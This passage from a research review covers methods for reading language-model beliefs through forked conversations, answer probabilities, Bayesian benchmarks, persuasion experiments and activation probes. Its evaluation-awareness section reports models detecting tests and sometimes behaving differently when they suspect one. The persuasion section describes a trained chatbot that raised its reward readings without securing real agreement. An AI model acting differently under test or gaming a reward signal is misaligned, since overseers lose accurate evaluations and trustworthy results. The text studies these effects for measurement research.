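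Geng and colleagues measured actions as well as answers. For a dilemma about a street performance without the right permits, they told the model it was a city official and asked what it would decide. For the political topics, the model used simulated tools, and another model judged which side its choices favoured. The table gives the percentage of answers and actions that changed sides, for models current in 2025.

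| Model | Debate: answers | Debate: actions | Reading: answers | Reading: actions | Research: answers | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
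| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |

Debate had a large but unequal effect on the models' answers and actions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their answers more often than their actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet did the opposite. When GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet faced persuasion over two to ten rounds, their answers shifted early, but their actions kept shifting as the conversation went on. Asking only for an opinion in a fork could therefore miss a change in what the model would do.

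Some of the changes in the models' actions may be ordinary variation between two attempts at the same task. Most models changed their answers much less after research than after reading, and GPT-5's figure fell from 13.5 to 1.7 per cent. But GPT-5's actions changed about equally often, at 10.1 per cent after reading and 9.9 per cent after research, and the two action figures were also close for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Repeating each task with nothing in between would measure the ordinary variation.

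An action may also be weak evidence of a belief. In the border-control example, an applicant arrived without documents and the model refused entry. The judging model counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, but someone who opposes stricter controls might also have refused entry because the existing rules require documents.

Even two ways of asking for an opinion in the fork can lead to nearly opposite conclusions about which persuasion techniques work best. Geng and colleagues had models choose a side and also rate their agreement from 0 to 100. When GPT-5 had to choose a side, presenting facts changed its answer most often (72.7 per cent) and appealing to values least often (60.8 per cent). On the rating scale, the appeal to values moved its answer furthest, by 35.6 points, compared with 29.4 for facts.

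### When the model recognises a test

Xu and colleagues left their checks out of the history to keep the models from detecting that they were being tested. A fork keeps the question out of the main dialogue, but the question is still part of the model's input inside the fork. That input, an argument about Sydney followed by a curt request for a one-word answer, looks a lot like a test.

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real conversations and coding sessions. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each closed family did best.

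That study measured whether models can recognise a test, but not how often they suspect one unprompted. *SayDo* offers some evidence on how often they do. On hazardous tasks where the researchers could see the models' reasoning, it included the suspicion that they were being tested in 19 per cent of single-turn episodes and in 6 per cent of episodes where they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

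A model may also register a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used the activations of six open models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies to test prompts showed no sign of awareness. The two kinds of prompt also differ in style, which may account for part of the separation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's silence about being tested is not evidence that it is unaware of the test.

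The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others, though it may have suspected tests more often in easier episodes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which steering a model's awareness of a test changed its safety behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside group declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

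These studies mostly concern safety, not factual questions asked mid-conversation. In the Canberra case, the most likely distortion is that the model treats the question as a quiz and gives the textbook answer, even though it would have kept agreeing with the user in the original conversation. The fork would then make the model's belief look firmer than it is.

Because forks take little compute, a researcher can use them to test for this. One fork after turn 2 asks for the capital in one word. In another, the user says he is labelling a map and asks which city to mark as the capital. If the second fork produces "Sydney" more often, the quiz format may have influenced the first, or the model may have been deferring to the user. A third fork, in which a colleague takes over the keyboard and asks about the map, helps to separate these explanations. Researchers have to repeat the comparison for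 each model, since Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another.

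## Reading belief from answer probabilities

A fork that asks for one word returns "Canberra" or "Sydney", and the word alone does not show how probable the other answer was. Suppose the model gives Canberra a probability of 88 per cent after turn 2 and 80 per cent after turn 3. Estimating the first probability to within 4 points by sampling answers takes about 250 forks. Reading it directly takes one pass through the model, so this method can show a belief weakening before the answer changes.

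### Scores for short answers

The simplest score compares only the answers that the question allows. If zᵢ is the logit of answer i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

where j runs over the allowed answers. This is the usual softmax, except that the sum leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, use it on multiple-choice questions, where the allowed answers are letters.

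With two answers, the log-odds carry the same information on a scale that has no ceiling:

log [p(yes) / p(no)] = z(yes) − z(no)

Logits of 6 for Canberra and 4 for Sydney give log-odds of 2, which corresponds to an 88 per cent probability of Canberra between the two answers. The choice between log-odds and probability matters most when a model is nearly certain. If the log-odds fall from 9 to 5, the probability only drops from 99.99 to 99.3 per cent, although the gap between the logits has shrunk by almost half.

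Yao and colleagues use log-odds to separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a user's claim moves it. They measure the lead of the model's own answer over the one the user suggests, first without the claim and then with it, and call the difference the push. A claim can make the model adopt the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. If a claim pushes two models by 3, and their original leads are 2 and 11, only the first switches. Counting switches would therefore make the second model look harder to influence, although the push was the same.

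Real models differ in this way. Base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, have smaller leads. In chat format, the typical lead was 2.1 for the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 and 5.9 for the 8-billion-parameter assistant version. But a plain "I think the answer is B" shifted the answers of Llama 3.1 models of both sizes toward B by 2 to 4.

A probability of 88 per cent is a good measure of confidence only if the model is right about 88 per cent of the time when it gives that figure. Temperature scaling corrects figures that are too high or too low. The researcher divides every logit by a single number T, as the operator's temperature setting does, but chooses T on questions with known answers so that confidence matches accuracy. If T = 2 fits best, log-odds of 2 shrink to 1 and 88 per cent becomes 73, but the leading answer stays the same. A value of T that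 works for isolated questions may not work after an argument, so the researcher should fit it on forks of similar dialogues.

### Longer answers and P(True)

Software may split "Canberra" into two tokens, and many answers are whole phrases. To score these, the researcher feeds the answer text to the model and reads the probability of each token in turn. *JET* (2026) sets out the calculation. For an answer y with m tokens, following question x,

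log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each extra token can only lower this sum, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Dividing by m gives the length-normalised likelihood, which *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) uses to choose between answer options.

Normalised and unnormalised scores can favour different answers. Suppose the model gives "Sydney", a single token, a probability of 0.30. It gives "Can" 0.35 and then "berra" 0.80, so the probability of "Canberra" is 0.28, slightly below "Sydney". The normalised score is the geometric mean per token, which is 0.53 for "Canberra" and still 0.30 for "Sydney", so "Canberra" now ranks first. Only the unnormalised score is the probability that the model would write the answer. The normalised score favours answers whose later tokens are predictable, as "berra" is after "Can".

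Scoring only the first token is quicker than scoring the full answer, but it can mislead. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes an edit to the models' computation that recovered the right first token on 82.7 to 92.5 per cent of the questions they had failed, but the full answer on only 30.5 to 38.0 per cent.

P(True) is the token probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true, unlike a confidence percentage that the model writes out. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at Anthropic had a model propose an answer and then measured P(True) for it. Larger models were well calibrated on true/false and multiple-choice questions in the right format. Their judgements improved when they first saw several of their own sampled answers.

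In the Canberra conversation, P(True) lets the researcher ask about each city in a separate fork, and the results need not add up to 1. Readings of 0.45 for Canberra and 0.30 for Sydney would fit a model that has suspended judgement, whereas a restricted softmax over the two cities would make that model appear to prefer one of them. If both readings were 0.9, the model would fail the coherence standard.

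### Removing the preference for a letter

Multiple-choice questions introduce another problem, because models often favour a letter whatever answer it stands for. The usual remedy is to ask the question in two forks with the labels swapped:

| | A stands for | B stands for | Probability of A | Probability of B | Reading for Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork 1 | Canberra | Sydney | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
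| Fork 2 | Sydney | Canberra | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In these invented numbers, Canberra is the more probable answer in the first fork and Sydney in the second. The average probability for Canberra is (0.75 + 0.45)/2 = 0.60. The average for the letter A is (0.75 + 0.55)/2 = 0.65, which is 0.15 above the 0.50 expected if the model had no bias towards either letter.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) prove that this average removes the preference exactly if the preference adds a fixed amount to the probability. They put each option in every position once, which takes K passes for a question with K options. A question with five options therefore needs 5 passes, while trying every possible order would take 120.

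The letter can't add a fixed amount to the probability near the ends of the scale, because adding 0.15 to 0.95 would give 1.10. If it instead adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, a model with log-odds of 2 for Canberra and a preference of 1.5 for A would show log-odds of 3.5 when Canberra is option A and 0.5 when it is option B. These correspond to probabilities of 97 and 62 per cent, which average 80 per cent, although the correct figure is 88. Averaging the log-odds gives the correct value of 2. A researcher who expects confident answers should therefore average log-odds, or at least check whether the two methods agree.

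### Belief paths as evidence comes in

BayesBench uses this kind of reading to track a model's belief through a conversation. In two of its four tasks, it also compares that belief with the result of Bayes' rule. Samanta and colleagues tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

In the simplest task, the model sees 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts the next one. If it has seen h heads in t flips and started with no view about the bias, the probability of heads should be

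(1 + h) / (2 + t)

After 8 heads in 10 flips, the correct value is 0.75. The models' readings generally moved in the right direction, but small models often stayed too close to 0.5 and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. Samanta and colleagues connect this overconfidence to earlier findings about assistants, including OpenAI's report that post-training made GPT-4 considerably less well calibrated.

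The way the flips were divided into messages also affected the readings. Qwen 2.5 3B's average error was 26.4 points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten per message, and 18.2 with all 100 in a single message. The evidence was the same each time, so at least some of the departure from Bayes' rule came from how the flips were divided.

The second task describes four types of film viewer by their average rating for each film, with the titles removed. The model sees 50 ratings by a new user, estimates which type the user belongs to, and predicts the rating of another film. The table shows the distance between its answers and the Bayesian ones, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 100 means no overlap.

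| Model | Distance: type of user | Distance: next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The larger models estimated the type better but were further from the benchmark on the rating. Some gap was inevitable because the Bayesian calculation used the full spread of each type's ratings, while the models were given only averages. This task also wrote the model's latest answer about the user's type back into the dialogue as its own reply, which a fork would not do. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model is less likely to change an answer it can see, so this may have distorted the later readings.

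The third task does use discarded questions. It splits 100 Reddit posts, in which someone describes a conflict and asks whether they were in the wrong, into separate facts. After each new fact, the researchers add a two-option question about the verdict, read the answer probabilities with the labels in both orders, and delete the question. In one condition, the model receives the facts with only "Noted." between them. In the other, it talks to a simulated poster who reveals them one at a time.

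Models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they talked to a simulated poster than when they were given the bare facts, especially early in the conversation. The larger models partly corrected this as evidence built up. Different instructions may account for some of the gap. Models given the bare facts were instructed to judge the case and reply with only a letter, while those talking to the simulated poster were instructed to converse, ask questions and point out what the poster might be missing, without just agreeing. The poster was actually at fault in only 14 of the 100 cases.

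In the last task, the simulated user is a patient and the model rates how urgent the case is. When the patient reported symptoms accurately, conversation lowered the final probability of the correct rating by 5 to 17 points in five of the seven models. It had no clear effect on the two largest models.

Samanta and colleagues call these readings elicited distributions, not direct readouts of internal belief. The Bayesian benchmark shows whether the readings respond sensibly to evidence, which is stronger support than a single correct answer. However, it cannot show that the model held the same probabilities before the question.

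### Yes/no readings during persuasion

Liu and colleagues, who fork the context of a model while a chatbot tries to persuade it, ask three yes/no questions in each fork. Besides asking whether the model has become more open to the proposal, they ask whether the chatbot understands its worries and whether the chatbot is persuasive. The score for each question is

s = p(yes) − p(no)

which runs from −1 to +1. They chose this over log-odds because log-odds have no limit, and they needed a stable scale for training.

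Their server returned only the 20 most likely tokens. When no form of an answer ("yes" or "no") was among the 20, they gave that answer a probability of about 3 in 10 million. To check this shortcut, they replayed 25 conversations and recalculated 309 readings with the full vocabulary. The correlation between the two methods was 0.984 to 0.989, depending on the question.

Despite that correlation, the two methods agreed much less closely on uncertain readings. They differed by 0.305 on average for the roughly 10 per cent of replayed scores between −0.95 and +0.95, and by 0.005 for the rest. A study of wavering beliefs depends on these uncertain readings, so it should use the full vocabulary wherever possible.

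Undecided readings were also uncommon, with 83.3 per cent of all scores above 0.95 or below −0.95. In one conversation, a lab manager urged a senior scientist to repeat an experiment before publishing. The scientist's score for openness was −0.96 after the second turn and +1.00 after the third, when the manager proposed a concrete 30-day plan. The model's view may have changed that suddenly, or the yes/no format may have hidden a more gradual change. Log-odds could help distinguish these possibilities, because they keep varying after the probabilities have levelled off.

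### When the reading becomes a reward

Liu and colleagues used the readings to train the chatbot, which changes what a high reading means. After each turn, the chatbot received a reward equal to half the change in the average score. These rewards add up to half the difference between the final and initial averages, so the chatbot could not increase its total just by prolonging the conversation. The model being persuaded was not trained, so it could not learn to answer "yes" more often, which would have been the most direct form of cheating.

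The chatbot could still learn to raise the readings without getting the agreement it was supposed to get. The researchers ran the training three times, combining the readings with a reward for the outcome and weighting the readings differently each time. The table shows the best version from each run.

| Weight of the readings | Average final score | Full acceptance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | 35.8 |
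| 0.5 | +0.67 | 52.5 |
| 1 | +0.67 | 30.0 |

The chatbot with the heaviest weight moved the readings as far as the best version did but won full acceptance much less often. Each weight had only one run, so the exact figures could be partly due to luck.

An analysis of 5,108 messages from the chatbots suggests a reason. Remarks that spelled out who would do what, and by when, increased acceptance the most, by 16.4 percentage points, but were the least effective at raising the readings. Open questions about the other model's concerns raised the readings the most but had no significant effect on acceptance. A chatbot trained too heavily on the readings therefore learned to make the other model report feeling understood, without securing a commitment from it.

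Across 720 conversations with six different persuaders, the change in the readings had predicted full acceptance well, with an AUROC of 0.881. But across seven versions of the chatbot saved during the three training runs, the average final reading was not clearly related to the acceptance rate. A researcher who trains on a readout needs a separate measure to check whether the readout still tracks the outcome.

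### Answers outside the expected format

The probabilities from a restricted softmax add up to 100 per cent even when the model gives the allowed answers almost no probability. For example, after turn 2 the model might give most of the probability to "I", the start of "I'm not sure", and only 0.6 per cent to "Canberra" and 0.2 per cent to "Sydney". The restricted softmax would then give Canberra 75 per cent. Reporting the total probability of the allowed answers before rescaling, here 0.8 per cent, reveals this. When the total falls below 1 per cent, BayesBench returns equal probabilities and a warning, which distinguishes a model that is unlikely to give any allowed answer from one that is evenly divided between them.

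A model can also split an answer's probability across several spellings. *BayesBench* counts "A" and "a", with or without a space before them, as the same answer. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which checks statements about images, adds up several forms of "True" and of "False" before taking the log-odds. This works for short labels, but an answer given as a full sentence, such as one that means "Canberra", can be worded in too many ways to list.

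*The First Token Knows* (2026) measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the 100 most likely first words of the answer, so it doesn't need a list. The score is 1 when one word has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. An even split between "Canberra" and "Australia's" would lower the score to 0.85, even if both answers went on to name Canberra. The paper compares this method with sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning, which would put those two answers in the same group but again requires repeated sampling.

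The opposite error is also possible, because a model can be certain how to begin without being certain of the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the assistant version of Gemma 4 31B gave nearly all its probability to one first token when solving school mathematics problems, yet forcing it to start with a different token hardly changed its accuracy. These tokens opened worked solutions, so the choice between them was probably a matter of style. This error should be smaller with one-word answers.

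Some commercial services limit access to token probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025) notes that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, though the answer labels were consistently among them. Kumaran and colleagues got no logits from o1-preview. Without logits, a researcher has to go back to sampling many forks.

### When the first token disagrees with the written answer

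The best-known objection to these readings is that a model's most probable letter may not match the answer it goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in six chat models. On survey questions about public issues, the most probable letter differed from the written answer 66.2 per cent of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3 per cent for the largest. On a test of general knowledge, the figures were 51.4 and 13.2 per cent.

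Many of the mismatches on the survey came from refusals, and others from replies that opened with a phrase such as "Sure". *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that researchers came to rank the options by first-token probability because early models followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret. Chat models write readable answers but often don't begin with an option's letter.

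Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* that even a valid letter can mislead, because a reply that starts with "A" may continue "A possible answer could be C". They address this by writing the beginning of the model's reply for it, ending in "my answer is:", so that the next token has to be the choice. Across 14 tests, this raised average accuracy for all eight models they tried, by between 1.8 points for Ministral 8B and 25.9 for Gemma 2 9B. However, Gemma 7B's score on a test of moral decisions fell from 77.5 to 64.3.

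Recent results suggest that the mismatch is largely due to format. Yao and colleagues told 13 open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer with a single letter, and started each reply with "Answer:". They read the model's answer from the logits, then let it continue writing. The written letter matched that answer at least 98.5 per cent of the time, except in two base models, which sometimes wrote no letter.

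This agreement does not show what the model would tell a user, because the written answer came from the same forced format. Starting the reply with "Answer:" also makes it harder for the model to refuse or express doubt, which it did at turn 2 of the Canberra conversation. A researcher can check for this by letting the model reply freely in a second set of forks and counting how often it gives the answer the probabilities favoured. If it mostly declines to choose, a reading of 88 per cent for Canberra describes the model's preference when it has to pick a city and overstates how firmly it would endorse one.

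## Whether the question creates the state it reports

Asking a question in a forked copy of the conversation keeps it out of later turns, but the model still reads the question before it answers. In the Canberra conversation, the researcher wants to know what the model believed at the end of turn 2. The model computes its answer about a dozen tokens later, after reading a request for Australia's capital that the user never sent. If that request changes the state the researcher meant to measure, the answer reflects the changed state, and deleting the copy afterwards does not correct it. In some cases, the model may have had no belief to measure until it read the question.

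### A secret number

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models play a form of Twenty Questions. The tested model saw ten numbers between 0 and 99, labelled 0 to 9, and had to secretly pick one. A second model tried to identify it with yes/no questions. After each reply, the researchers forked the dialogue and asked the first model which label it had selected. They also ran the game with ten named things, such as a panda, instead of numbers.

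Their main measure is the drift rate, the number of times the answer changes from one fork to the next, divided by the number of turns. Where a service returned probabilities, they also measured how far the whole distribution over the ten labels moved. For this they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical:

D(Pₜ ‖ Pₜ₋₁) = Σ Pₜ(i) log [Pₜ(i) / Pₜ₋₁(i)]

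Here Pₜ(i) is the probability of label i after turn t. The two measures can give conflicting results. If two labels go from 51 and 49 per cent to 49 and 51, the answer changes but the divergence is below 0.001. If they go from 55 and 45 per cent to 99 and 1, the answer stays the same but the divergence is 0.54.

| Model | Numbers: drift (%) | Numbers: KL | Named things: drift (%) | Named things: KL |
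|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 0.66 | 22.6 | 0.75 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4 | 0.99 | 11.3 | 0.17 |
| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 28.6 | – | 11.1 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38.5 | 0.62 | 37.7 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning | 54.3 | – | 27.0 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.0 | – | 12.3 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71.2 | – | 33.4 | – |

Almost every dialogue contained at least one change. The models ran at temperature 0, except for some of the reasoning versions, so random sampling does not explain most of the drift. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its number after every turn, whereas picking one of ten numbers at random each time would produce a change only 90 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's changes on the named things had a very small divergence, so many may have been between nearly tied answers.

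The model that judged the games found no contradictions among GPT-4o's yes/no replies, yet GPT-4o's forked answer changed in 43 per cent of turns. Luo and colleagues treat the forked answer as the model's internal belief state and conclude that models secretly switch targets while their replies remain consistent.

They then tried to remove the drift by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on 1,009 dialogues, using two kinds of training separately and together. One trains the model to reproduce recorded answers to the hidden question. The other penalises the KL divergence between each forked distribution and the first one in the same dialogue.

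| Training | Drift (%) | KL | Dialogues with a contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 3.30 | 100.0 |
| Recorded answers | 31.6 | 0.47 | 14.3 |
| KL penalty | 14.0 | 1.41 | 100.0 |
| Both | 14.5 | 1.46 | 95.2 |

The penalty cut the drift rate by more than half, which Luo and colleagues describe as better goal persistence. But the model still contradicted itself in every dialogue, whereas a model that had a target and used it would also give consistent replies about it. The penalty acts directly on the forked answer, so the model may have learned only to repeat that answer.

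### Deferred commitment

Suppose a user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and to reply only "DONE". The operator sets the temperature to 0, so the model writes the same tokens in every run. A few turns later the user asks for the number, and the operator raises the temperature for that one answer. The model names 7 in one run and 3 in another. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that in a case like this the model had no secret target that could drift.

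Before the user asked, the two runs contained the same tokens, and the tokens fix everything the model has computed, so the model could not have already chosen 7 in one run and 3 in the other. The difference arose when the program sampled the answer. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed.

The idea predates this dispute. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, credit Shanahan and colleagues, who earlier used Twenty Questions to argue that a chatbot is better described as a superposition of characters than as one character who has settled on an answer. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, formalize the idea by proving that an agent with access only to the public conversation cannot guarantee both that the conversation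 leaves the secret undetermined and that its replies fit one fixed secret. When two secrets fit the conversation so far but require different replies, the agent's reply probabilities are the same for both.

Private reasoning is an exception. A model that writes "I'll take 7" in its reasoning has made a choice specific to that run, and it keeps the choice if the service leaves the reasoning in the context. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, many services discard reasoning after each turn, but newer Claude models keep it by default.

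Shkolnikov tested his argument on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He gave each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. A program supplied the "DONE" and all the yes/no replies, so every copy of a game had the same history. When he asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread across the ten options and changed from turn to turn, much as in the original study.

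In a second version, the hidden instructions stated the secret, for example option 8. The models gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared. When Shkolnikov instead let a model sample a choice and left it in the transcript, later answers matched it about 99 per cent of the time. Luo and colleagues had also found that models keep to a target stated in the context, so the two sides agree on much of the behaviour but disagree about what can be inferred from the answers when the context contains no target.

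In the original number game, the opening instructions warn the model that a special phrase will override all other rules and require it to give the label. Shkolnikov compared this override with plain questions and found that the wording changed the answers mainly in games with no stated secret. We would expect this if the question helps produce the answer in those games but retrieves an existing answer in the others.

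Some drift is also necessary for good play. If 7 is the most probable answer and the model then tells the user that its number is even, the next fork should return a different number. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe an ideal player that never picks a secret and bases each reply on a random draw from the numbers still possible. In their simulation of a similar game with five-digit numbers, an opponent needed an average of 5.92 guesses to beat either this player or one that had picked a number at the start. Winning or losing such games therefore cannot show whether a player had a secret.

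Forking a conversation several times from the same point can show whether the question creates the state it reports. Baldelli and colleagues ask the model to reveal its secret word in one fork. In each of the others, they ask whether the secret is a particular word that fits the game so far. A model with a secret should confirm the word it revealed and reject the rest. Ordinary chat models failed this test regardless of size, but models with private memory answered consistently.

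### A disposition to answer

Shkolnikov's argument refutes the claim that a model made a secret choice and later switched to another, but it does not refute belief as Geng and colleagues define it, a disposition to answer. Their p(y | x, c) depends on the question, the context and the weights, so it is identical in every run with the same tokens. A model can be 88 per cent disposed to answer "Canberra" before anyone asks, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. In the 1-to-10 game, the model also has a disposition, perhaps 30 per cent for 7 and 5 per cent for 3, and sampling picks a single number from it.

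On this definition, the drift that Luo and colleagues measured is real, because the model became disposed to give a different answer to the same question as the game went on. They were wrong to describe this as a change in a hidden target.

The argument also depends on the answers varying between runs. If every run returned 7, the runs might all have made the same early choice, and comparing them could not show whether they had. Similarly, a model's factual belief, such as which city is Australia's capital, should be the same in every run with the same history, so finding nothing specific to one run is not evidence that the model lacks the belief. Shkolnikov limits his claim in a similar way, accepting that models may contain belief-like representations. He cites the steering experiments by Mendozza and Søgaard as the kind of evidence that can distinguish a representation from a later report.

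But many researchers hope to find more than a disposition. Suppose a conversation has been entirely about gardening, and a fork asks for the capital of Australia. The model will almost certainly answer "Canberra". It had that disposition all along, but its activations need not have represented anything about Australia until it read the question. After turn 2 of the Canberra conversation, the activations probably did represent something about Australia before the fork asked. The fork gives the same kind of result in both cases, so researchers have to examine the activations from before the question to tell them apart.

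### Moods before and after a question

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared activations before and after a question, though they studied moods instead of facts. They tested eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, on topics such as moving house and being turned down for a job. After every turn, they asked the model, in a fork, how happy it was "right now", from 0 to 9. They asked about interest, focus and impulsivity in separate forks. They calculated each rating from the answer probabilities, so 70 per cent on 5 and 30 per cent on 6 would give 5.3.

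They also used a linear probe for each mood, which scores how far the activations lean towards one pole, such as happy, and away from the other. They compared the rating with the probe's score at three points:

- across the model's last reply, before any rating question;
- at the token where the model begins its answer to the rating question;
- at the token where it begins its next ordinary reply in the original conversation.

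The next ordinary reply is the control. It follows the same dialogue as the answer to the rating question, and only the user's latest message differs. Without this control, a change in the probe's score might only reflect the difference between an average over a whole reply and a reading at one token.

The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings the probe explained. The middle column covers only the combinations of model and mood with a clear positive relationship at that point, and the last column covers all 32 combinations.

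| Where the researchers read the probe | Clear relationships only (%) | All combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last reply, before the question | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Start of the answer to the question | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| Start of the next ordinary reply | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The rating therefore had little connection to the state it was supposed to report. Over ten turns, average ratings rose for three of the four moods (happiness, interest and focus), while the probe's scores for them fell.

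The question also moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to its value at the next ordinary reply. A question that didn't mention mood, about the length of the model's last reply, moved the score by the same amount. Questions about the reply's formality or the user's mood had similar effects. Scores at two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between scores at the answer to a mood question and at the next ordinary reply was only 0.12.

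Part of this shift may come from the format. Every question asked for only a single digit, while ordinary replies were short paragraphs. The activations at the start of a reply help determine what the model writes next, and a lone digit has no cheerful or gloomy tone. The typical spread of scores after the mood question was also only a fifth of that at ordinary replies. An ordinary request that also called for a bare number, such as how many boxes to buy for the move, would help separate the effect of the format from that of being asked for a rating.

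The probes were reasonably good. When Martorell and Bianchi steered a model along a probe's direction, a separate model identified which of two replies leaned towards the intended mood with a median accuracy of 82 per cent. But the higher figure after the question may be partly circular, because the model computes its rating from the activations at that same token, so the probe may be picking up the number the model is about to give. The ratings were also not specific to the mood being rated, since that mood's probe had the strongest relationship with the rating in only 9 of 32 combinations, about the 8 expected by chance.

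### Steering before and after the question

The model can still use the earlier activations when it produces a rating, because the question does not erase them. Martorell and Bianchi tested whether models do this by changing the activations directly.

Steering the entire input moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations. Averaged over the models, the difference between steering one way and the other was 2.1 points for happiness and about 1 point for each of the other moods. The researchers also tried 20 random directions in two of the models, and the probe's direction moved the rating more than any of the random ones in only 4 of 8 cases. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction.

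Llama 3B was steered separately before and after the start of the question. The table gives the resulting change in the rating, in points.

| Mood | Entire input | Before the question only | From the question onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

For three of the four moods, changing the state before the question made almost no difference to the rating, even though the change moved the probe's score across the last reply by 9 to 16 times its normal spread. Across the eight models as a whole, asking how the model had felt while writing that reply did little better at recovering the earlier state.

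These results are stronger evidence than the correlations, because they show which part of the input the rating depends on. But they come from one small model, and an artificial push may not work like a naturally occurring state. Martorell and Bianchi found that larger models shifted somewhat less after the question, but their ratings matched the earlier state no better. Their largest model had 27 billion parameters, and none of the models reasoned before answering.

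### When an answer settles

After a model reads a question, its answer may settle well before it appears in the text. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers was even, and required a five-line reply with the verdict at the end. At each token of the reply, they measured the probability of phrases that would give a yes or a no. They counted the answer as settled from the first point where the eventual verdict had at least 88 per cent of the two verdicts' combined probability and stayed ahead from then on.

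In three versions of this task, the answer settled 17 to 20 tokens before it became readable. In a harder task, which compared two sums, it settled 31 tokens before. The model got about 16 per cent of the comparison problems wrong. On eight of those, it had settled on the wrong verdict beforehand, so the measure follows what the model will write, whether or not it is correct.

This method measures a preference without adding a new question. The result still depends on which answer phrases the researchers choose to score, and they do not present it as a measure of belief independent of wording. The method also cannot show what the model believed before the original question, because the researchers took every measurement after the model had read that question.

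Zhang and colleagues also point out a problem with testing for early commitment. Decoding at temperature 0 follows a fixed rule, so a copy that continues from the middle of a reply must end with the same verdict as the original. The verdicts would match even if the preference had changed several times during the reply. Scoring both possible answers at each step avoids this problem.

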